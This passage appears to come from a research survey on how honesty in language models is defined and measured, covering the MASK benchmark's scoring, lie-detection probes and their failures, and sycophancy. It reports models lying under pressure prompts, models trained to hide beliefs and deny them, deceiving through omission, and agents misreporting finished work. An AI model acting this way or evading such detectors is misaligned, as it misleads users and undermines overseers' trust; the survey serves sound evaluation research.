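Researchers have to decide what a scale of honesty measures before they can extend it from short chats to day-long tasks. They use the word "honesty" for at least four things. Suppose a manufacturer has recalled a heater because of a faulty thermostat, and a customer asks three AI shop assistants whether the heater has any known faults. The mistaken assistant has missed the recall and says no. The misleading assistant knows about the recall and replies, truthfully, that the heater passed every safety test before it went on sale. The guessing assistant knows nothing about the heater but says the thermostat is faulty.

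| Standard | Mistaken assistant | Misleading assistant | Guessing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The statement matches the model's belief | Passes | Passes | Has no belief to match |
| The model admits what it doesn't know | Thinks that it knows | Has nothing to admit | Fails |
| The model doesn't set out to mislead | Passes | Fails | Arguable |

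Each row defines a different measurand and requires different evidence. A grader needs only the facts to check whether a statement is true, but the other standards require evidence of what the model believes, knows, or is trying to make the customer think.

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found no consensus among AI researchers on which of these counts as honesty. An early and influential definition was close to factual accuracy. Later work split between "epistemic honesty", which is admitting the limits of one's knowledge, and "interactive honesty", which includes not misleading users and not pandering to them. Under the interactive definition, sycophancy is a form of dishonesty, so tests of sycophancy and honesty should agree. If honesty only means matching statements to beliefs, their results could differ.

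### TruthfulQA

In 2022 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions from a model. Larger models at first did worse because they repeated the misconceptions more often, but still larger ones later reversed the trend. A model that has learned a misconception and repeats it is wrong but isn't lying, so neither result shows whether models' statements match their beliefs. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues argue that developers often mistake such tests of accuracy for tests of honesty. They cite a 2023 document in which Anthropic defined its honesty evaluations as testing whether models provide "accurate and factual information".

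The habit persists. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead*, train models on one half of TruthfulQA, test them on the other and report the result as "Honesty". Their score is

$$TI = \frac{\text{truthful answers}}{\text{all answers}} \times \frac{\text{informative answers}}{\text{all answers}} \times 100$$

TI multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by declining to answer. But this product can differ from the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. If half of a model's answers are true but empty and the other half are informative but false, TI is 25%, although no answer is both. On one base model, their method scored 39.60%, against 18.82% for an earlier method. That may be a real improvement in avoiding misconceptions of a kind the model had trained on,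 but the score doesn't compare what the model says with what it believes.

### How MASK compares statements with beliefs

Ren and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, designed MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) to separate honesty from accuracy. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, made with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. The benchmark has 1,000 public examples and another 500 held back to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. Each example goes through four steps.

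1. *The proposition.* The testers begin with a checkable claim that has one variable part, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They also record the true answer (the rate was 11.4%).

2. *The pressure prompt.* A human writer composes a realistic situation in which a false statement would serve some other aim, such as a press statement or a grant proposal. In some prompts the system prompt gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. Others ask it to write disinformation, to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood, or to stand by something false that it said earlier.

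3. *The belief questions.* In separate conversations with a neutral system prompt, the testers ask about the proposition directly, three times. For yes/no propositions they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. Whether stable answers amount to a belief is a further question.

4. *The comparison.* An LLM judge reads the answers but doesn't decide whether the model lied, because Ren and colleagues found direct verdicts unreliable. The judge only extracts the value that each answer gives to the proposition, and a program compares the values. A phrase like "some people say" commits the model to nothing and counts as no value.

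An example counts as "honest" if the model's statement matches its belief and as a "lie" if the two differ. If the model evades under pressure or has no stable belief, the example counts as neither. Accuracy is measured separately by comparing the belief with the true answer.

Two parts of the definition of lying rest on assumptions. The testers don't check for intent, which they assume is built into the scenarios. When the system prompt supplies the facts, they also don't ask what the model believes, and assume it believes what the prompt told it. These cases make up 27% of the held-out examples, according to Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's public leaderboard.

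Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated procedure on 86.4% of them. They also asked GPT-4o, out of character, whether its previous answers had been honest. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases that were clearly honest or clearly lies. These figures are respectable for a first instrument, but labelling errors may matter more than sampling error. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of the examples, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and the result could easily shift by more than that if the labelling errors mostly went in one direction.

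MASK measures how often a model lies on prompts chosen because they produce lies, so its lie rate is also not an estimate of how often the model lies in ordinary use. The prompt writers tested their prompts on seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, and one filter kept only prompts that had drawn a deceptive response. This selection may have raised the lie rate most for those seven models.

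Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the leading models, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6%. No model gave an answer that matched its belief even half the time. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to score higher on accuracy (rank correlation 0.87) but lower on honesty (−0.60).

### Three scores from the same answers

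Suppose a model gives 100 answers under pressure, of which 50 match its belief, 20 contradict it and 30 evade the question. If only lies count against the model, its score is 1 − 20/100, or 80%. If only truthful answers count in its favour, the score is 50/100, or 50%. If the tester drops the evasions, the score is 50/(50 + 20), or 71%.

None of these is a mistake. The 80% is the rate at which the model avoids lying, and the 50% is the rate at which it says what it believes despite the pressure. The 71% matters most to a user who has received a definite answer and wants to know whether the model believes it. MASK's official honesty score is the first kind, so an evasion counts as much in the model's favour as a truthful answer. Applying all three rules to the full results that Ren and colleagues published gives very different pictures of the same models:

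| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Only lies count against it | Only truthful answers count for it | "Neither" dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 47.6% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 21.6% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 13.9% | 51.5% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 14.2% | 18.4% |

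Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, ranks first in the full results under the official rule and last if only truthful answers count. It avoided lying mainly because it did not commit to an answer or had no stable belief to contradict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B look equally honest in one column, but Claude scores more than twice as high in the next. Scale Labs acknowledges that the official score rises for models whose beliefs are unclear.

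This affects the finding about size, because small models have fewer stable beliefs and so fewer chances to lie. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples where a model had no stable belief, the negative correlation between size and honesty weakened. When they also counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten runs of the same prompt, the correlation disappeared. In a note to the LessWrong post announcing *The MASK Benchmark*, the team says it is confident that models don't become more honest as they grow, but not that they become less honest.

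In the comments on that post, a reader argued for leaving evasions out of the scoring, since evading is neither clearly honest nor clearly dishonest. One of the benchmark's creators replied that this would mean judging each model on a different set of examples, but conceded that MASK marks lies of omission as evasions. The misleading shop assistant would therefore improve its score by talking about safety tests to avoid mentioning the recall. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes another dataset, Liar's Bench, which includes strategic omission and evasion through irrelevant truths. A model could do well on MASK and badly on Liar's Bench without either result being wrong.

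### Later runs of MASK

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports applying the same method to 18 models, some of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. For some models, the accuracy and honesty scores differed widely, in both directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84.46% for accuracy and 48.71% for honesty, while QwQ-32b scored 38.69% and 64.36%. Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate than the 8B version (72.88% against 64.38%), but their honesty scores were almost identical. Claude Sonnet 4 did well on both, with 85.41% for accuracy and 93.53% for honesty, so a model can be both knowledgeable and honest. These results are good evidence that the honesty score measures something other than accuracy. They are weaker evidence that QwQ-32b is honest, because a model that seldom gives stable answers will tend to score low on accuracy and high on not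 lying.

The formula in Shanghai AI Lab's report excludes evasions, but the figures don't seem to come from it. The report gives Llama 3.1 70B an honesty score of 56.22%. In the original MASK results, the same model scores 56.5% if only lies count against it and 38.4% if evasions are excluded. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), which altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, has the same confusion. It describes its score as the fraction of honest answers and reports a starting value of 53.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. In the original results, that model answered honestly 24.7% of the time and avoided lying 55.1% of the time, so the score is probably the share of answers that aren't lies. If so, the increase to 81.2% with the best method doesn't show whether the altered model told the truth more often or just evaded more.

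When teams seem to use the same rule, their results sometimes agree well. Llama 3.3 70B scores between 51.9% and 55.1% in the original paper, the Shanghai report, the steering experiment and the leaderboard. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, the original results imply 76.5%, while Shanghai AI Lab reports 56.18%. This 20-point gap is far too large to be sampling error, but a different treatment of unstable beliefs might explain it. By the metrologists' standard, MASK is reproducible for only some models.

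The leaderboard scores models on the 500 held-back examples. The highest score was 96.13% in the version that Scale AI's *MASK* dates to September 2025. Scores in Scale Labs' latest version range from 42.40% to 96.28%, and four models share first place because their margins of error overlap. The test is thus close to its ceiling for the best models and can no longer separate them. Scores reported elsewhere still vary widely. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45% for the coding model it assesses and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Lies We Can See* (2026) re-ran MASK on 12 models and found high scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. It describes the score as the fraction of pressured prompts that a model answers truthfully, but the benchmark's creators define it differently.

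Companies also use these numbers to make decisions. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) uses MASK to measure deception, defined as the rate at which the model lies. According to the commentary *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company had set a 50% limit on the dishonesty rate and then released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9%. If the limit applies to the share of all answers that are lies, a model could meet it with 45 lies, 5 honest answers and 50 evasions out of 100, even though 90% of its definite statements would be lies. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* lists a test called "MASK-Rectified", so the company's newer figures may not be comparable with its older ones.

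### Honesty as a matter of trust

All of MASK's scores rest on the assumption that honesty concerns the relation between statements and beliefs. The philosophers Nathan Howard and Nicholas Laskowski think this is too narrow, because people can be dishonest without asserting anything, by cheating in a game or breaking a promise. University of Maryland's *Nick in Political Philosophy* (2026) summarises their view of acting honestly as "pursuing an activity according to rules you're entrusted to follow". An honest act vindicates the trust that those rules entitle another person to. Bluffing is therefore an honest move in poker, because the other players expect it, but stacking the deck is not.

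One of their cases concerns an accountant who promises the boss to lie to the auditors and then does so, keeping the promise but betraying the auditors' trust. Many of MASK's pressure prompts put a model in a similar position, with the system prompt as the boss and a user or reader as the auditors. The benchmark scores only how the model treats the user or reader. Most people would probably agree with that choice, but the definition of the measurand should state whose trust counts.

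Laskowski argued in 2025 that an AI system that is honest in this sense is also aligned, meaning that it acts on the right human values, because it follows the norms people expect of it. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2026) also base safety on honesty, but mean something quite different by it. They propose a system that only makes predictions and has no goals of its own. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, describe this system's task as reporting the probabilities that follow from a fixed set of starting assumptions and the data. An honest answer from such a system is the correct probability given those inputs. If the correct probability is 0.7 and the system reports 0.9, its error is 0.2. This error is well defined, though usually very hard to compute.

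Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reject both arguments. They argue against Laskowski that dishonesty is sometimes right, as when a murderer asks where the intended victim is hiding, so an honest system need not be an aligned one. They argue against Bengio and colleagues that honesty has to do with trust, and that we trust only what we can appropriately treat as a person. We rely on an alarm clock, but it doesn't betray us when it fails. A safety case that depends on the system not being an agent should therefore refer to the system's reliability, as one would with a calculator. This objection applies to the word "honesty" and not to the quantity, since the error of 0.2 is just as measurable under the name "unreliability".

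Nejati-Mehr and colleagues define an act as honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. In conversation, this means following the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative talk, which require a speaker to be informative, relevant and clear as well as to say what they believe. Saint Athanasius, rowing past pursuers who asked where Athanasius was, answered "Not far away". He believed what he said, so a test that only compared his statement with his belief would count him as honest, but he deliberately told his pursuers less than they needed. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues count his answer as dishonest, though less so than a lie.

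The broader definition also covers a system that deceives by first changing its own beliefs. Owain Evans and colleagues warned in 2021 that a system required only to say what it believes has an incentive to adopt whatever beliefs it would benefit from stating. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues compare this to a detective who takes a pill to believe temporarily that the earth is flat, so as to pass a lie detector and infiltrate a flat-earth society. The detective's statement is sincere, but it is part of a dishonest plan. A MASK-style test would record only whether the statement matches the belief.

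### The missing social role

What counts as cooperative depends on the speaker's role. A lawyer in court who omits facts that would hurt a client isn't being dishonest, though a friend who did the same might be. A creationist biology teacher who teaches evolution says things she doesn't believe, but does what her pupils trust a teacher to do. If a language model were in her position, MASK's comparison would record a lie.

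Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that AI systems have no settled role of this kind. OpenAI describes AI as an agentic tool, while Anthropic describes it as a brilliant friend with the knowledge of a doctor and a lawyer. People use the same model as a research assistant, a therapist or a romantic partner, sometimes switching between these within one conversation. Without a settled role, the exchange has no agreed purpose, so there is no fixed standard of honesty to apply.

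A measurand can depend on stated conditions and still be well defined. The definition of the steel rod's length, for example, names a temperature. A tester could likewise specify that the model is acting as a pharmacy's assistant, that the customer is the person whose trust matters, and that the purpose is to choose a safe medicine. Pharmacists already work under fairly clear norms. The score would then be a measurement of honesty in that role, provided that honesty so defined met the other conditions for a measurand.

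If nobody specifies the model's role, the resulting uncertainty in its score depends on how many answers the role affects. Suppose that 70 of a model's 100 answers are honest in any role, 20 are dishonest in any role, and 10 would be honest from a lawyer but dishonest from a friend. The model scores 80% as a lawyer and 70% as a friend. If every value from 70% to 80% is equally acceptable, the definitional uncertainty is 10/√12, or about 2.9 points. A tester could accept that when comparing models whose scores differ by 30 points. If 60 answers depended on the role, the uncertainty would be about 17 points, and most rankings would mean little. Nobody has yet counted the role-dependent answers in MASK or any of the other tests discussed here.

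Engineers can correct a rod's length for temperature, but nobody has a comparable law for converting a model's honesty as a lawyer into its honesty as a friend, so each role needs its own test. Some roles are also too unsettled to write down. There is no established practice of being a friend with a doctor's knowledge and millions of other friends, so a tester who wrote norms for that role would be inventing the standard they were measuring against. Honesty is therefore defined only relative to a role where people already agree on the role, and it is partly undefined in open-ended chat, which is a large part of how people use these models.

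xAI relied on a similar distinction when it released Grok Code Fast 1. It said that the MASK result didn't raise serious concerns because the model was meant for coding and not for use as a general assistant. That is a fair objection to applying a score from press statements and grant proposals to a programmer's assistant. But it leaves the model's honesty as a programmer's assistant unmeasured, including whether it would report that its own code had failed a test.

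## Does measuring honesty require measuring beliefs?

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses the example of a model trained to answer that the sky is green to explain why the answer alone doesn't reveal whether the model is lying. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It may have come to believe that the sky is green, in which case it is sincere but wrong. Or it may have learned to give the answer as a reflex, with no belief behind it.

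If honesty is agreement between what a model asserts and what it believes, it can't be defined more exactly than belief. When the model's belief has no definite value, the honesty of its answer doesn't have one either. Testers can try to measure belief by questioning the model or examining its internal states, or they can redefine honesty without reference to belief.

### Asking again in a neutral setting

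The easiest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it when it has no reason to lie, as MASK does. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, define a model's "default belief" as the view its ordinary assistant persona consistently expresses without any incentive to lie. They sample five answers to each question and keep only the questions on which the model agrees with the facts.

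Researchers have to choose how many answers must agree to count as a belief. A model that gives one answer to a yes/no question 80% of the time will give three identical answers in about 52% of trials, but five identical answers in only 33%, so the stricter test will find fewer beliefs in the same model. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) avoid a cut-off in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* by measuring confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. They take the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token, then draw 20 more answers at random. The model's confidence is the fraction of those 20 that have the same meaning as the first answer, so 14 matches give 0.70.

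Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also require that a measured belief stay the same when a statement is reworded without changing its meaning. For example, a model should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike. If it doesn't, the tester has no single belief to compare with the model's statement. Passing this check shows that the model's answers depend on content rather than wording, but they may still misreport its beliefs, since a model with a secret can deny it in every wording.

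A neutral prompt can also affect the answer. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) note in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a model can base its answer on anything in the prompt or missing from it, so no wording can elicit what the model "really thinks" independently of the prompt.

Economists have a way to make people's reports more trustworthy, which is to pay for accuracy. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who reports a probability $x$ receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the event happens and $1-x^2$ if it doesn't. Someone whose real confidence is $p$ can expect to receive

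$$1 - p(1-x)^2 - (1-p)x^2$$

The expected payment is largest when $x = p$, so reporting one's real confidence earns the most. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't receive the money and might not care about it. Testers who rely on neutral questions must therefore assume that the model has no motive to lie when answering them. That assumption is easy to accept when the question is about the capital of France, but not when it is about the model's own hidden aims.

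### What a probe learns

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on them. The tester runs statements with known truth values through the model, records the activations $h$ at the last token of each, and adjusts the weights $w$ and $b$ until the formula

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

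separates the true statements from the false ones. If the probe later classifies one of the model's own assertions as false, the tester has grounds to suspect a lie.

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt an early probe of this kind on Meta's LLaMA 30B. They trained it only on other subjects, but it classified 81–83% of scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy was 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised this accuracy only to 53–60%.

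They argue that the problem goes beyond this one probe. Testers have to train probes on statements they can label with confidence, and for these statements truth coincides with many other properties, such as being commonly believed or easy to verify online. A probe that tracks one of those properties will do as well in training as one that tracks truth. Telling the two probes apart often requires disputed statements, which nobody can label reliably.

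A method called contrast-consistent search does without labels. It gives the probe a statement and its negation, and trains it to assign them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that make this penalty small:

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term rewards probabilities that add up to 1, and the second rewards confidence. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this method, the penalty was low but accuracy was only 50–57%. At the last layer, the probe averaged 0.968 on statements without a negation and 0.035 on negated ones, so it had mostly learned to recognise negation. Logical consistency can't rule this out, because many properties other than truth divide statements from their negations.

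Even an accurate probe may not reveal a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe the forecasts.

### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief. It can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

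| Condition | What it requires | Why it is hard to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about things the model should know | Other properties coincide with truth in the test data |
| Coherence | It respects logic and survives rewording | Probes have failed on simple negations |
| Uniformity | One method of reading it works across subjects | The direction that marks truth can differ even between plain and negated statements about cities |
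| Use | The model relies on it to work out what to say | Nobody understands the model's overall algorithm well enough for a general test |

The forecasts in the uncle example are not used. To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers can change the representation and watch the output. For example, they could push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and see whether the model stops recommending an umbrella in the rain.

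Uniformity poses a problem for measurement because Herrmann and Levinstein treat it as a pragmatic requirement that depends on the available methods. A better way of reading activations could make a scattered representation look uniform. By this standard, a model could start to qualify as having beliefs because the instruments improved, even though the model had not changed.

### Personas and changing representations

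A model told to play a flat-earther will deny that the Earth is round. Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes then match the persona or the model's default belief. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, each answering as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 personas, including a medieval physician and a conspiracy theorist. In the easier of two tests, each answer comes after the system prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed just by recognising the persona. In the harder test, the true and false answers both come after the persona's prompt.

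The scores below are for Llama 3.3 70B. Each gives the probability that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a lower score means the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

| Material used to train the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona's prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
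| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' new mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the last column, the instruction might be to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, with "(13)" and "[11]" as the answers the probe compares. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rank wrong answers that followed the instruction above correct answers that didn't. They had apparently learned to detect compliance, which usually accompanies truth in their training data. Some also tracked how likely an answer was, or what the persona privately believed.

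The new probe trained partly on prompts that order the model to answer wrongly, which separates truth from compliance and likelihood, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. The 0.976 is better evidence that it follows truth. Other confusions probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the tests for compliance, likelihood and persona belief, but 0.171 on the harder persona test.

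These scores treat the assistant's belief as the model's belief. Von Klinski and colleagues chose this definition for safety reasons, since a falsehood can harm a user whatever role the model is playing. The definition gives the probe a definite target, but that target depends on a stipulation about whose belief counts.

What is being measured may also change during a long conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for factual answers on Gemma 3 27B and then replayed conversations to the model. After a conversation about the model's own consciousness, the probe's readings reversed for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), but stayed roughly the same for questions about basic science. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether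 they were conscious, the readings flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. They changed much less after stories clearly presented as fiction.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing roles rather than changing its beliefs. If they are right, the probe doesn't measure belief in these conversations. If the beliefs do change, a tester has to state when in the conversation the model held them.

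### Lies that come from training

Telling a model to lie is convenient for research, but developers also want to detect lies that a model has learned in training. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained 13 models to hide something. Some, for example, treat the user as female but deny knowing the user's gender. The belief appears in these models' written reasoning, and one of them used the feminine "allée" when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. On unfamiliar tasks, the gender models acted on the belief in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other.

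The researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so 0.5 is chance. For an earlier probe, the median fell from 0.85 on lies told on instruction to 0.52 in this test. It fell from 0.81 to 0.65 for the researchers' "Did you lie?" probe and from 0.85 to 0.50 for a classifier based on answers to unrelated questions. An LLM judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

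The results on instructed lies were more encouraging. Across 31 models, all four detectors worked better on the more capable ones, though this doesn't show that the same holds for trained lies.

Testers could correct an honesty score for a detector's errors if they knew its error rates. If it flags a share $t$ of lies and a share $f$ of honest answers, and flags a share $m$ of all answers, the true lie rate is

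$$\pi = \frac{m-f}{t-f}$$

The denominator equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. At a balanced accuracy of 0.65, the denominator is 0.30, so an error of one percentage point in $m$ becomes an error of 3.3 points in the lie rate. At a balanced accuracy of 0.50, the denominator is zero, and the detector gives no information about the lie rate.

Finding $t$ and $f$ requires examples in which the tester already knows what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular, because demonstrating a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can validate detectors only on lies they can detect in some other way. They conclude that current detectors may help in a wider audit but can't support high-confidence claims about beliefs. Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss the misleading shop assistant. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector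 Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) reports that some models reliably deceive without making false statements.

### A measure without beliefs

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) proposes a purely behavioural measure of epistemic honesty, defined as the disposition to make claims in proportion to one's justification for them. The measure uses 3,000 questions that a model should usually be unable to answer, with 750 each on invented people and things, events after the model's training data ends, very obscure facts, and values blacked out of a supplied document.

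A program sorts the responses into abstentions, hedged answers, unqualified correct answers and unqualified wrong answers. With $A$, $H$, $C$ and $W$ for their shares, the Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ) is

$$\text{EHQ} = 0.30(A+H) + 0.45(1-W) + 0.25K$$

$K$ measures calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. It covers only the unqualified answers, which the program groups into ten confidence bands:

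$$K = 1 - \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\,|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$ and $n$ is the total. Claude 5 Sonnet scored 0.737 for restraint, 0.840 for avoiding unqualified falsehoods and 0.857 for calibration. These scores give it an EHQ of 0.813, the highest of the 14 models. GPT-4o mini had the lowest, 0.315. All the models ran without step-by-step reasoning.

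As a check, Şenol and colleagues restored the blacked-out values in 259 documents, and the models answered 99.2% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.4-mini got all 259 right but had an EHQ of 0.41, so its low EHQ doesn't come from an inability to read a document.

The sorting program is less reliable. In a sample of 560 responses, it classified about 14 percentage points fewer responses as abstentions or hedges than human reviewers did. When the researchers used the human labels instead, the same four Claude models took the top four places.

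It is doubtful that the result measures honesty. Because the four shares add up to 1, the formula can also take this form:

$$\text{EHQ} = 0.75(A+H) + 0.45C + 0.25K$$

Apart from calibration, an abstention earns 0.75 and a correct unqualified answer earns 0.45. A model that knows an obscure fact and states it can therefore score lower than one that knows it and pretends not to. This could affect real scores, because the models answered 23.6% of the obscure questions correctly and without qualification. An unqualified wrong answer loses 0.75 whether the model guessed, misremembered or lied.

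EHQ is thus better described as a measure of cautious, well-calibrated assertion. It has a clear procedure and is useful for assessing a model that answers medical questions, but calling it a measure of honesty assumes that models don't hide what they know. The weights are also a value judgement, as Şenol and colleagues say, and they recommend different weights for different uses.

### Whether models know what they know

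Other behavioural tests measure separate parts of self-knowledge. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) distinguishes calibration from sensitivity, which is the ability to give higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones. A model that reports 100% confidence when it is right and 99% when it is wrong has perfect sensitivity but very poor calibration.

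Sensitivity partly depends on how good the model is at the task. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ adjusts for this. Meta-d′ is how well an ideal observer would have to perform the task to produce the model's confidence ratings, and d′ is the model's actual performance. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the information available from the task. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 each did three tasks, such as detecting whether a sentence was missing a "the". All the ratios were between 0.5 and 1, with some clear differences between models and tasks.

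Ni and colleagues count this kind of self-knowledge as honesty, provided the model expresses its confidence faithfully. They found that agreement among a model's sampled answers correlates strongly with its accuracy but tends to overstate it. They trained models to predict this agreement before answering, then corrected the predictions using 1,000 labelled questions. This achieved about 98% of the performance they got with more than 560,000 labels.

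Tests of stated confidence can't distinguish a model that misjudges its accuracy from one that misreports its judgement. Suppose a model claims 90% confidence, its sampled answers agree 75% of the time, and it is right 60% of the time. If the agreement rate is the model's real confidence, then 15 points of the 30-point gap between claim and accuracy are overstatement, which bears on honesty, and the other 15 are misjudgement. Without that assumption, nobody can divide the gap this way, so even a behavioural test needs some account of belief to separate dishonesty from error.

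### Realists, interpretationists and sceptics

Realists hold that a belief is an internal state that helps produce the model's behavior, so poor results from probes may show only that the probes are poor. They can also point to von Klinski and colleagues' new probe, which was trained on cities, Spanish translations and chemical symbols but still worked on personas that denied the Moon landing. This result supports accuracy and uniformity but doesn't establish use. Establishing use would require changing the representation and observing the effect.

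Interpretationists, following the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, hold that a model's beliefs are whatever best explains its behaviour as a whole, assuming the model is mostly right about obvious things. The French translation is evidence of this kind, because a belief that the user is female explains the model's use of "allée". In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein thought that language models did too little for this approach to work on its own. Agents that edit files and run programs now provide more evidence. If an agent reports that its code is finished but keeps looking for a bug, its actions are evidence that it doesn't believe its report.

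Sceptics such as Emily Bender and Murray Shanahan have argued that a language model only predicts which words follow which. Shanahan compares saying that a bare model knows something to saying that Wikipedia knows it. Levinstein and Herrmann answer that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit but still needs beliefs about companies, and keeping track of what is true could likewise help a model predict text. This is a good reply to the claim that models can't have beliefs, but it doesn't show that they do. The reversals that Lampinen, Shanahan and colleagues found also fit the sceptical view that a model plays roles.

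The three views differ little on whether a model believes that Paris is in France. If the model gives the same answer however the question is worded and acts on that answer, and a sound probe gives the same result, realists and interpretationists will both say that it has the belief. A sceptic can describe the same pattern without calling it a belief. Whichever view is right, a tester can compare the model's statements with that pattern.

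### Cases without a definite belief

In other cases, there may be no definite belief to compare with the statement:

- *Unstable answers.* The model's answer changes between samples or wordings, and no version has a better claim than the others to be its belief.
- *Conflicting roles.* The persona and the default assistant disagree. A definition can specify the assistant, but after a long conversation it may be unclear what the assistant's view would be.
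- *Isolated reflexes.* The model has learned to produce a sentence, and nothing else that it does depends on whether the sentence is true.
- *Vague or disputed claims.* Levinstein and Herrmann give the example "France is hexagonal", which is roughly true on a map and false in geometry. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, use a probe with more than two classes, which avoids forcing every statement into "true" or "false".

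A belief that is hard to detect can still be definite. If a model consistently uses feminine forms for a user whose gender it denies knowing, there is good reason to call the denial a lie, even if no probe detects the belief. Better instruments could help detect it, but they wouldn't help with a model that calls the sky green if nothing else it says or does depends on the sky's colour.

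## Is sycophancy one property or several?

Testers can look for sycophancy without settling what a model believes, because they can ask a question with and without the user's opinion and compare the answers. But researchers have used the word for very different behaviours. Suppose a café owner shows a chatbot a weak business plan. The chatbot yields on a fact if it works out a yearly profit of £20,000 but agrees when the owner insists on £50,000. It praises weak work if it calls the plan brilliant. It endorses bad conduct if the owner mentions hiding the café's debts from a partner and it replies that this is understandable. It withholds criticism if it never points out that the plan leaves no money for rent.

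### What experts count as sycophantic

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, built a taxonomy from 70 papers published since 2023. They sorted behaviour by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so explicitly or implicitly. Two members of the team then independently assigned each paper to one or more of the taxonomy's eight groups and agreed 88.3% of the time.

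| | Checkable claims | Opinions and values | Traits and abilities | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Drops a right answer for the user's wrong one (44 papers) | Adopts the user's opinion (30) | Praises the user or their work (12) | Endorses feelings, warranted or not (11) |
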